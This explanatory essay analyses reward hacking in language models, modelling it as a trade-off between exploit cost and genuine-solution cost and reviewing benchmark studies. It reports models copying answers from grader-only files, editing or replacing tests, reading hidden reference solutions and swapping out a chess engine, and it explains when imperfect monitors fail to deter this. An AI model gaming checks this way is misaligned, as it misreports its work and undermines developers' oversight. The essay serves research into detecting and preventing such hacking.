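# Exploit Cost, Genuine-Solution Cost and Where Reward Hacking Concentrates

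## Reward hacking and the two costs

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in its scoring or setup, against the task's evident intent. AI researchers have long known about it. It matters more now because developers increasingly train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on tasks that a computer can score automatically, and the models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the work.

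*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was given a 50-megabyte log from a computer service and asked for the IDs of all requests that met certain conditions, such as a time window and particular error codes. The straightforward approach is to parse the log, filter it, remove duplicates and write out the list, which takes about eight tool calls (single actions by the model, such as running a command or a short script). In one run, o3 instead listed the contents of the task folder, found the matching IDs in a file meant only for the scoring program, and copied them into its answer. That took two calls, and the answer was correct. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the search properly.

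So o3 could do the task, and inability does not explain the copying. More likely, it copied because copying was easier. Almost any agent starts by listing a folder, so even finding the shortcut took almost no effort. Several researchers explain reward hacking this way: a model exploits a flaw when that costs less than solving the task. This explanation also has a consequence for where hacking should turn up as models improve.

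### How a model learns from a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program, another model working from a rubric, or a person. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but their scores vary and need checking against human judgement. Human experts set the standard for grading, but they are too expensive to grade the huge number of attempts that training requires.

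Tasks that a program can check are therefore appealing. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the usual method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces several attempts at the same problem, and a rule-based checker scores each one against a reference. The algorithm then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

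Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Six attempts fail, one passes because the code is right, and one passes because the model edited the tests. The group average is 0.25, so both passing attempts score 0.75 above it. The algorithm reinforces them equally because the score depends only on whether the tests pass.

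Startups now sell training tasks to AI labs. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at these startups and labs. Typical tasks were fixing a bug so that a project's tests pass, finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a replica of Airbnb, and building a pivot table in a replica of Excel. Asked what makes a good task, the interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

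### Why passing and doing come apart

A reward has to be measurable, which makes it simpler than the intention behind it. Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning for many kinds of task, attributes reward hacking to this gap in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The gap is easy to see in programming, where test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the code (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). The grader applies the model's changes and runs the tests, so it can't distinguish an agent that worked out a fix from one that looked up the same fix.

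Agents sometimes look up answers instead of working them out. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, found agents searching the project history for later versions of the code. The evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

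In these cases the tests may be sound, but an answer is available to the model. A grader can also accept wrong answers. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of flaw into mathematics training to watch models learn to use them. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In the other, the checker accepted any negative number. The two flaws need different repairs, because removing a leaked answer does not fix a checker that accepts wrong ones.

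Graders also reject good work. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 essay by the blogger 1a3orn, gives two examples from carefully built benchmarks. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that mathematicians had reviewed. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified and found that 18.8% of the tasks it examined had tests for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. A model that reasons correctly on a problem with a wrong answer key scores zero. If such a problem ended up in training, it could reinforce only ways around the grader. Nobody outside the labs knows how common such tasks are in training, but 1a3orn guesses that FrontierMath is better than most.

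### What counts as a hack

An exploit is a way to earn the score without doing the intended task, such as copying the leaked IDs or editing the tests. A genuine solution does what the task's designer intended. Most attempts that earn the score are clearly one or the other, but many are not. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems in a workspace where cheating was easy, and repeatedly found what they call heuristic solutions. For example, a program might work properly on small inputs but return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. This could be cheating, or it could be the best effort of a model that could not do better. Gabor and colleagues classed it as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

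The hack rate is the share of runs in which a model uses an exploit or, by some definitions, attempts one. It can depend heavily on what counts as an exploit. On the 145 *EvilGenie* problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hardcoded test answers 2.1% of the time and submitted heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time. Reasonable people could disagree about whether heuristic solutions count. Its hack rate is about 23% if they do and about 2% if they don't.

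Definitions differ in other ways too. Thaman counts any run whose logs contain an exploit, even if the final answer is right, so o3's copied IDs count. Wang and colleagues count a response only if it loses the reward once they close the loophole or replace a leaked answer with a wrong one. Detection methods also matter. The evaluation organisation METR found some of the cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by reading runs with suspiciously high scores. This works well for exploits that produce unusually high scores, but it would probably have missed the log search, where o3 got an ordinary pass. Comparing hack rates across studies is therefore risky, and comparisons within one study are usually more reliable.

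The honest pass rate is how often a model solves a task when it does not use an exploit. The cleanest way to measure it is to remove the exploit and run the task again, as Thaman did with the log search. As tasks get harder, a model's honest pass rate starts near 100% and at some point drops towards zero. The edge of ability is the range of difficulty over which it drops. This range differs between models, and better models reach it at harder tasks.

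Genuine-solution cost is the effort a genuine solution takes, together with the chance that the attempt fails. Exploit cost is the effort of finding and carrying out an exploit, plus the expected penalty and any reluctance that training has instilled. A model may roughly compare the two costs in its written reasoning, but training can also lead it to favor the lower-cost route without any deliberation, because that route turns up more often among the attempts that earn the reward.

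### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A model tends to exploit when the exploit costs less than a genuine solution.
2. Growing ability makes genuine solutions to easy tasks cheap, which leaves little reason to exploit them.
3. Growing ability also makes exploits cheaper to find and carry out.
4. Training moves on to harder tasks, where genuine solutions are expensive again.

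If all of this holds, reward hacking should concentrate on tasks at or just beyond the limit of a model's ability, and should shift to harder tasks as the model improves.

Wang and colleagues explicitly state that hacking occurs when exploiting the loophole is easier than solving the task. They mostly assume this rather than test it, and they base a detector on it. The detector cuts a model's written reasoning short at various points, forces an answer, and checks how early the model can get the reward. A model that needs very little of its reasoning has probably taken a shortcut. The detector works well on the flaws they planted, but it is designed to find low-effort hacks, so its success cannot show that all hacks take little effort. They also tested the premise more directly by disguising the leaked answer as a short arithmetic expression (3×3+3 in place of 12). The more steps the expression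 needed, the longer the model took to learn the exploit, though it eventually learned every version.

Thaman calls the same idea a "complexity framework", in which hacking emerges when exploits are simpler than honest solutions given how the agent searches. Because of that last condition, a trivially easy exploit does not count as simple for a model that never comes across it.

*Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025), a blog post, contains an earlier version of the argument that covers more of it, though its author warns that nothing in the post has been tested empirically. The post gives the example of a superintelligent system asked to write quicksort, a textbook sorting routine. Writing the routine would be easier than deceiving the grader in some elaborate way, so the system would probably just write it. But developers wouldn't build such a system for tasks this easy. They would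 keep pushing it towards the limit of what it can do, where deceiving the grader becomes attractive.

The quicksort example makes the second step look safer than it is. Even when a task is easy to solve, a model can still choose an exploit that takes less work. o3 could have solved its task in eight tool calls, which is not much work, but it used an exploit that took two. An easy task is safe from hacking only if the exploit takes some effort to find, or if training has made the model reluctant to use it.

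There is good reason to believe the third step, since much of what makes a model better at solving problems also makes it better at getting around them. A forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, lists some of the habits that reinforcement learning can teach: persistence, creativity, a willingness to try long shots when nothing better is available, and perhaps even attention to how the scoring works. All of these also help with honest work. *The Verification Horizon* adds that cleaning up a task beforehand removes only the shortcuts its designers can foresee, while others emerge from how an improving agent gathers information. On any given task, then, both costs fall as models improve, but the four steps don't establish which falls faster.

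The fourth step concerns how training works in practice. If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, the algorithm has no difference between attempts to learn from. Barber and Denain report that developers therefore want tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time, and one interviewee suggested that a task might be discarded once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Tasks in this range are close to the edge of the model's ability. But these pass rates also count passes obtained through exploits, so unless someone has checked for exploits, a 3% pass rate may include no honest passes.

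### Three predictions

The total amount of reward hacking may rise as models improve. If the cost of exploits falls faster than the cost of genuine solutions, more tasks become worth exploiting, and designers cannot close flaws as fast as models find them. *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* leans toward this view, predicting that the capacity for reward hacking will grow with capability once reinforcement learning begins.

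The opposite prediction is that hacking will fall, because better models can do most of what people ask of them, developers harden their tasks, and training against exploits makes models more reluctant to use them. This prediction has some support from inside the industry. Barber and Denain remark that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the preceding year, though it remained a top concern for the people who build training tasks.

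On the third view, hacking stays near the edge of a model's ability and moves with it. Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less on *EvilGenie* than its older ones. But the benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and solving more of them was associated with hacking less, so Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that the hacking had only been "pushed to harder tasks".

On a fixed set of tasks, a real decline in hacking looks the same as a shift of hacking to harder tasks. Telling them apart requires testing each model on tasks at the limit of its ability and knowing what share of its work is that hard. Suppose a model hacks on 20% of tasks at its limit and never on easier ones. If a tenth of its work is at the limit, its overall hack rate is 2%. If users give it harder tasks and that share grows to a third, the rate rises to nearly 7%, although the model has not changed.

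## When an exploit pays on a single task

The idea that a model exploits when exploiting is cheaper is easier to examine with numbers attached. Take one task, with a pass worth 1 and a fail worth 0. The model can use an exploit, attempt a genuine solution or give up. Each option has a value in the same units as the score:

- Exploit: *q* − effort − expected penalty − trained reluctance
- Genuine attempt: *p* − effort
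- Giving up: 0

Here *q* is the chance that the exploit earns the score, and *p* is the honest pass rate. Under the decision rule, the model takes the option with the highest value. Some experiments offer almost exactly this choice. In one test in *Breaking Bad* (2026), a model given a programming problem can solve it honestly, fail it honestly, or cheat by calling a function named zzz.

The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured a model's reluctance in fractions of a pass. Suppose an exploit works 90% of the time and takes little effort, but the expected penalty and the model's reluctance together reduce its value by 0.40 of a pass.

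| Option | Chance of passing | Effort | Penalty and reluctance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Genuine attempt, easy task | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Genuine attempt, hard task | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine attempt, same hard task, stronger model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |

The weaker model solves the easy task, where a genuine attempt is worth 0.85 and the exploit is worth 0.45, and exploits the hard one. The stronger model solves both. Each model switches to the exploit at the difficulty where a genuine attempt is worth 0.45. If the weaker model's value for a genuine attempt falls linearly from 0.85 at difficulty 0 to 0 at difficulty 10, it switches at about 4.7. The stronger model still gets 0.60 from a genuine attempt at difficulty 10, so it switches at a difficulty above 10.

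That assumes the exploit is worth the same to both models. A stronger model might well carry it out more reliably and with less effort. If its exploit worked 99% of the time and cost 0.01, the exploit's value would be 0.58, only just below the value of solving the hard task. The switching point moves outward only when ability raises the value of genuine attempts more than the value of exploits.

Without the penalty and the model's reluctance, the exploit would be worth 0.85, as much as solving the easy task. If the two totaled 0.60 instead of 0.40, the exploit would be worth 0.25, and the weaker model's switching point would move from 4.7 to about 7. If they totaled more than 0.85, the exploit would be worth less than giving up, and the model would not use it at any difficulty.

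A little reluctance can be enough to prevent exploits on easy tasks. In the log search that o3 cut short, the honest route took eight tool calls and the exploit took two. If each call lowers a route's value by 0.01 and both routes are sure to pass, the exploit is better by only 0.06, and any larger penalty or reluctance would have made the honest search better. The same small reluctance would not change the choice on a task that the model usually fails. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models never hacked on standard tasks but occasionally did on harder versions with the same exploits available, and Thaman interprets these results in this way.

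### Penalties, and an older theory of crime

Economists have used this kind of calculation for decades. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time on something else. If the offence brings an income *Y*, the chance of conviction is *c* and the punishment is equivalent to losing *f*, then the expected utility is

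*c* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *c*) × U(*Y*),

where U turns income into satisfaction. On this view criminals need not have unusual motives. Their costs and benefits differ from other people's.

In Becker's model, punishment reduces offences, but so does a rise in the income available from legal work or an increase in what Becker calls "law-abidingness", perhaps through education. Higher legal income resembles an AI model becoming better at genuine solutions, and greater law-abidingness resembles a trained reluctance to use exploits.

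Becker also observed that with near-certain conviction and a punishment larger than the gain, a state could cut crime "almost at will". He didn't recommend this, because police and courts cost money and prison harms people besides the prisoner. The policy with the smallest total loss to society therefore usually leaves some crime unprevented.

The same idea applies to training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes cheating under a weak grader as a "perfectly rational policy". In the coding experiments it discusses, o3-mini models learned to tamper with tests in nearly 80% of attempts when the grader couldn't detect the tampering, but not when the grader penalised it.

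*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent hacking, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from LeetCode. A flaw in the setup let the model replace the function that ran the tests with its own. The project then added a monitor and subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution whenever the monitor flagged a hack, so a caught hack earned nothing overall. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0%.

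Imperfect monitors are more interesting. Suppose a monitor is right with probability *a*, whether or not the attempt is a hack, and ignore effort. A hack that always passes is worth 1 − *a* on average. An honest attempt is worth *p* − (1 − *a*), because the monitor sometimes penalises it by mistake. The hack is then worth more whenever

*p* < 2(1 − *a*).

If the monitor is 90% accurate, hacking pays on problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time. If it is 70% accurate, hacking pays on problems that the model solves less than 60% of the time. So an inaccurate monitor deters hacking on easy problems but not on hard ones.

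The project tried this by flipping some of the perfect monitor's labels. At 90% accuracy, the trained models hacked 15% of the time on average, and hacking took over in one of three runs. But a different monitor, which read the model's internal activity, kept hacking at 0% despite being only 80% accurate during training. The formula would have put it between the two. Its errors probably weren't spread evenly across hacks and honest attempts, and the project suggests the monitor may have detected early signs of hacking. Inaccurate penalties also made the models worse at programming, a drawback of enforcement much like those in Becker's essay.

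Outside training, a penalty matters only if the model responds to it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applied ideas from criminology to AI agents and tested the effect of announcing surveillance. The announcement cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43% but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen models. Yet when the DeepSeek and Qwen models refused to cheat in hypothetical scenarios, they cited deterrence more often than the other models did. A model's stated fear of punishment is therefore a poor guide to how much a threat will change its behaviour.

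### What a scoring rule can encourage

Becker's model takes the rules as fixed and predicts who will break them. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked which scoring rules lead people to improve rather than game the score.

Their main example is a student who divides limited effort among studying, cheating on the test and copying the homework. The teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Gaming raises either mark faster than studying does. But to match one hour of studying on both marks, the student would have to cheat for 40 minutes and copy for another 40, or 80 minutes in total. Studying is therefore the better use of time overall, and the teacher can weight the two marks so that it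 is the student's best choice.

If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating and copying. No choice of weights would then help, and neither would any more complicated rule under which better marks never lower the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that if any such rule can produce the intended effort, a simple weighted sum can too. Whether such a weighted sum exists depends only on how much of one kind of effort can replace another, not on how much effort the student has available.

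On a task with a single pass/fail score, a model will choose the most efficient way to pass. If that is an exploit, only a penalty or a tendency to avoid exploits can offset its advantage. Using several checks can help if each needs its own exploit, since a genuine solution passes all of them at once. Extra checks don't help if the model can take over the grader, because that one action passes every check.

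Kleinberg and Raghavan's student differs from an AI model partly because they assume that more effort always means a better mark, so the student spends all of it and never gives up. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who want to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully understand how the classifier works. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) summarises another extension, which covers many rounds of evaluation. In that extension, improvement carries over from round to round but gaming does not, which lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. This result is less reassuring for AI training, because a model can reuse a learned exploit on every later task with the same flaw.

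### Two meanings of cost

An exploit can be easy to carry out but hard to find. People discussing reward hacking often use "cost" for both kinds of difficulty. Effort is the reasoning, tool calls and time a strategy takes during a run. Discovery difficulty is how unlikely the model is to find the strategy at all during training.

Training often doesn't penalize effort. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, an answer earned 1 if it passed the checker and 0 otherwise, however much reasoning it took. Effort can still matter indirectly when length or time is limited. *Steering RL Training* capped answers at 1,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Thaman's benchmark stops each task after 15 minutes. A genuine solution that exceeds the limit fails, so the effort it requires lowers *p*.

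If effort isn't counted against either approach and there is no penalty, the rule reduces to comparing *q* with *p*. An exploit that always works is then better than any genuine approach that sometimes fails, even on easy tasks. The model in *Steering RL Training* behaved roughly like this. After training with the flaw and no monitor, it hacked on 79% of the evaluation problems. On another 14%, it tried to replace the test function even though its code was correct.

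The same experiment shows how hard an exploit can be to discover. The exploit needed only a few lines of code, and sometimes the replacement function contained only a return statement. Yet before training, the model attempted it in just 0.09% of answers. Training compared 16 answers to each problem, so at that rate each group had a 1.4% chance of containing at least one attempt. The model still learned the exploit in every run, after 80 to 100 training steps.

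Wang and colleagues' disguised answers also fit this, because the extra arithmetic delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. This is better evidence about the difficulty of discovering an exploit than about the effort of using it, since the longer arithmetic carried no penalty.

Discovery cost also varies between models and is hard to measure. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were slow to learn hacks in training. When prompts did not ask for hacks, the Qwen models' exploit rate fell below 5%, while that of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models stayed at about 25%. In related work on 1,200 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, EleutherAI tried to estimate early in training how likely a model was to use a given exploit, but a standard statistical technique for estimating rare events did poorly.

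Once a model has learned a set of exploits, effort may matter more. Thaman quotes a model's reasoning for changing a speed test's settings: "This is simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm." "Simpler" refers to effort, and "more reliable" to the chance of success. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's choice. The single-task rule also doesn't explain how training turns a rare exploit into a habit.

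### Why the rule predicts a plateau

In the worked example, the exploit is worth 0.45 on both a hard task and an impossible one, so the model exploits everywhere beyond the switching point and the hack rate plateaus as difficulty increases. But the claim that hacking concentrates at or just beyond the edge of ability holds only if the hack rate, or at least the number of hacks, falls again as tasks become hopeless.

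Real models don't switch at a single point, but allowing for this only smooths the curve and still doesn't produce a peak. A common way to model noisy choice is to make the probability of each option proportional to exp(value/*T*), where a larger *T* means more randomness. With *T* = 0.2, the weaker model exploits the easy task 12% of the time and the hard one 83% of the time. On an impossible task, where a genuine attempt has a cost of 0.30 and never succeeds, it exploits 89% of the time.

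The switch becomes even less sharp when the estimate of *p* changes during a run. *Breaking Bad* found that an internal signal that the task was going badly tended to rise before a Qwen model hacked, but no fixed level of that signal made a hack inevitable.

So far the evidence looks more like a plateau. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty. Harder levels of the word game Wordle, for example, allowed fewer guesses. Two exploits were always available. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with every step in difficulty. However, the hardest levels may still have been winnable, so the hack rate could fall at even higher difficulty.

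*BAITBENCH* (2026) is weak evidence for a peak, because the fall in its hacking rates partly reflects its definition of hacking. It planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found hacking in 82.5% of decisions on one type of task and 72.5% on another, but in only 16.3% on a classification task with no real pattern to learn, where a model can't honestly do well. Agents frequently read the hidden answers on that task and used them to choose between candidate solutions. The judges had instructions not to count this as hacking in itself if the submitted solution didn't incorporate the leaked answers and did no better than chance on held-out data.

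Exploitation can peak at intermediate difficulty if exploits get harder along with the task. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model people with different scores who face a pass mark and can manipulate their score, genuinely improve, or do nothing. Manipulation costs less than improvement but tends to raise the score by less. Suppose the pass mark is 60, passing is worth 1, and improvement costs too much to be worthwhile. Manipulation costs 0.30 and adds between 0 and 20 points, with every amount equally likely. Someone who is *g* points short then passes with probability 1 − *g*/20, so manipulation pays only if *g* is less than 14. People scoring between 46 and 60 manipulate, and those below 46 do nothing. When improvement costs little enough to be worthwhile, some people further from the mark choose it, but those just below still manipulate.

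The peak appears because manipulation can only close a limited gap. Some exploits of AI tasks have the same limit. A model whose program passes nine of ten tests may need to write a special case for just one, while a model with no working program has to fake every result. But replacing the test function works equally well however bad the program is. Whether hacking peaks or levels off may therefore depend on the kind of flaw in the task.

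*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that models from before 2024 would have found many recent hacks too difficult even if they had tried them. *q* is therefore higher for stronger models. A peak requires *q* to be lower on harder tasks, though, and this difference between models doesn't by itself make it so.

Giving up on hopeless tasks could also produce a peak, but only if giving up becomes more attractive as tasks become more hopeless. If giving up earns 0, an exploit worth 0.45 is better however hopeless the task. A reward of 0.50 for admitting failure would make giving up better than the exploit on every task, so the hacking would disappear instead of forming a peak. The condition could hold if a grader accepted "this can't be done" on an impossible task but rejected it on a merely difficult one, or if a model that quit early never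 came across the exploit.

The remaining possibility is that developers and users rarely set hopeless tasks. Suppose a model hacks on 80% of tasks beyond its switching point, and that out of 100 tasks, 25 are just beyond that point and 5 are hopeless. It hacks on 20 of the tasks just beyond the point and 4 of the hopeless ones. The number of hacks peaks near the switching point even though the hack rate does not. This peak depends entirely on the mix of tasks, and it would disappear if people gave the model enough hopeless ones.

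*We need to RL less*, a forum post, argues that tasks which overstrain a model push it towards hacking. It tentatively suggests training on tasks that a model passes in about four tries, an honest pass rate of roughly 25%. In the worked example, that rate would be too low to stop the hacking, because a genuine attempt would be worth less than 0.25 and the exploit is worth 0.45. The model would have to pass more than 45% of the time even if the effort cost were zero, or the penalty and reluctance would have to be larger.

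## What happens when genuine solutions get harder or impossible

If the cost argument is right, models should hack more when a task gets harder and its exploits stay the same. Researchers can test this fairly directly, and in most experiments so far, models did hack more. The reason is less clear, because harder tasks usually take longer too, and a longer run gives a model more chances to come across an exploit.

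### Harder tasks with the same exploits

Thaman wrote a standard and a hard version of each main task. The tasks fall into four families: building a data pipeline, investigating service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. The hard versions have 2 to 10 times as much data, more decoys, adversarial inputs, stricter formats, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. An honest success took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. Thaman meant both versions to have the same exploits.

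None of the 13 models hacked less on the hard versions. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Hack rate, standard tasks | Hack rate, hard tasks | Hard-task rate expected from longer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

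The last column is a rough calculation, not a measurement. It supposes that every tool call carries the same small chance of a hack, and that a hard task simply has 23 calls where a standard one has 12. A model with a standard rate of *h* would then have a hard-task rate of

1 − (1 − *h*)^(23/12).

For o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the hacking rate expected from longer runs alone equals or slightly exceeds the rate Thaman observed. Their extra hacking on hard tasks could therefore come entirely from longer runs, without the models weighing the effort of hacking against the effort of a genuine solution. Longer runs explain much less for the three models that rarely hack on standard tasks. GPT-4o's rate, for example, more than quadrupled, whereas longer runs alone would have roughly doubled it. That fits the idea that a little reluctance is enough to prevent hacking when a genuine solution takes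 little effort, but not when it takes a lot.

The low-rate models have the fewest hacks to count, and Thaman warns that a rise from 0% to 1% or 2% is not statistically significant for any single model. The evidence for an increase is that no model's rate fell and that the pooled increase across models is statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

The hard versions also change several things at once, so the experiment can't show which part of genuine-solution cost matters. More data mainly adds effort, while tighter limits and extra hidden checks make honest work more likely to fail. The decoys are also a concern, because Thaman lists decoys and cached answers among the material that a hardened environment should keep away from the agent. If the hard versions contain more of this material, they may also give the agent more to exploit.

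Thaman also varied task length by chaining up to seven steps, each of which needs the output of the one before. Hack rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. Some increase is almost inevitable, because each added step is another chance to hack. If each step had an independent 3% chance of a hack, a two-step chain would have a 6% chance and a six-step chain a 17% chance. But that would produce a smooth rise, so it doesn't explain the jump at five steps or the flattening afterwards.

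Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. The agent can confirm its own work on the earlier steps, but from the fifth step on it has to submit work that may fail for reasons it can't detect. If this is right, uncertainty about passing matters at least as much as the amount of work. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, though, so the slight fall at the end means little.

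### Separating effort from the chance of failure

The games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* come closer to separating the two parts of the cost, because each game gets harder in a different way.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The levels ran from 3 disks to 7. With *n* disks, the shortest legal solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so it grows from 7 moves to 127. The method is the same at every size, and larger puzzles are harder mostly because they take more work. The researchers planted a bug that allows a larger disk to go on a smaller one. A player who uses it can put every disk but the largest on the spare peg in reverse order, move the largest, and then stack the others on top of it, which takes only 2*n* − 1 moves. The bug saves 2 moves with 3 disks and 114 moves with 7.

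In the 15-Puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order, the researchers scrambled the board with 5 to 50 random moves. More scrambling also adds work and probably makes mistakes more likely.

Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden five-letter word, got harder when the number of guesses fell from six to two. This shortens the game, whereas the other two games got harder by becoming longer, so it lowers the chance of winning without adding work. Wordle is the most informative of the three because its harder version gives a model less time to discover the bug, or to trigger it accidentally with an illegal move, while the harder versions of the other two give it more.

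The paper illustrates the general rise in hack rates with an easy and a hard game of Wordle played by the same model. In the hard game, the model noted that it had only two attempts, read the game's source code, found the planted bug and decided to use it. The individual hack rates are rough because each model played each level of each game ten times. At that sample size, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A consistent direction across five levels and several models is better evidence than any single rate.

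Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, moved from games to 89 practical command-line tasks, such as recovering a damaged database or speeding up a slow query. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder marked as administrative and logged every access to it. They sorted the tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly: 40 took up to 5 minutes, 27 took between 5 and 15, and 22 took longer or were never solved by any model. The solving times came from runs in which agents were forbidden to read the folder, and the hack rates from separate runs with only a general warning against unintended solutions. If both had come from the same runs, hacking could have made hard tasks look quick.

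Averaged over five agents, the hack rate was higher on harder tasks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 60% of these runs, while the other four agents hacked in 12% to 25%, so Gemini accounts for nearly half of the combined rate. Solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The hard group includes compiling a large program and training an image classifier, which are slow but may be well within a model's ability, because an agent may spend much of the time waiting for the computer.

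Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, measured how much the reward for a task varies over repeated attempts, which tracks the edge of a model's ability more closely. The reward varies little when a model always solves or always fails a task, and most when it sometimes succeeds. Gui ran nine models three times each on 20 software tasks. Nearly every model sometimes searched for a leaked answer, though there was none to find, and these searches clustered on the tasks with more variable rewards.

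Hacking seems to peak at the edge of the models' ability, but the data barely extend beyond that point. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke hacking, and those with the least variable rewards seem to be easy rather than too hard for the models to solve. No model looked for a leaked answer on two of the tasks, which were correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file-type label. The results therefore support a rise in hacking from easy tasks to difficult ones, but provide little evidence about what happens on even harder tasks.

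### Tasks with no genuine solution

The cost rule predicts that models will hack about as often on impossible tasks as on very hard ones, unless the value of the exploit or of giving up changes.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes tasks impossible by altering the tests in two programming benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects. A "one-off" alteration changes a single expected answer, such as 2 to 3, so that a correct program fails. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted every pass as cheating.

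GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 on 49%. These rates are far higher than those Thaman found on solvable tasks, but the benchmarks are too different to compare directly. Zhong and colleagues also did not measure hacking on the original, solvable versions of their tasks.

A few of the tasks may not be impossible. Zhong and colleagues checked their SWE-bench alterations by running the new tests on the project's known fix and on the unchanged code, and they discarded any task that either could pass. A different correct fix might still pass. In one example, the original test requires an error message to contain the name of a missing attribute, and the added test requires it to contain the name of the property whose code looked up that attribute. An honest message that names both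 would pass both tests. Zhong and colleagues did not check the LiveCodeBench alterations this way because that benchmark lacks standard solutions. On the other hand, the cheating rate excludes failed exploits, so the true rate of attempts is probably higher.

Results also vary widely among supposedly impossible tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. No genuine solution could pass in either case, so the cost of a genuine solution can't explain the gap. The lack of tools in the main LiveCodeBench runs doesn't fully explain it either, because GPT-5's rate was around 0% when agents had tools. A more likely reason is that a test's wrong answer is easy to spot beside a short problem statement, so the model detects the contradiction and stops as instructed. In a large project, it may treat the failing test as a sign of a bug that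 it hasn't fixed yet.

Giving agents an easy way to stop can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the two OpenAI models' cheating on impossible tasks seems to have depended on the lack of such an option.

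In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research made honest success nearly impossible in a different way, by having models play chess against an engine far too strong for them. The models had access to the game's code, and a language model judged their behaviour. Thaman names o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 among the models that gamed this setup, and *BAITBENCH* describes agents that replaced the engine with a dummy. The chess case is useful because the task has consistent rules and no faulty test, and the model isn't good enough to win.

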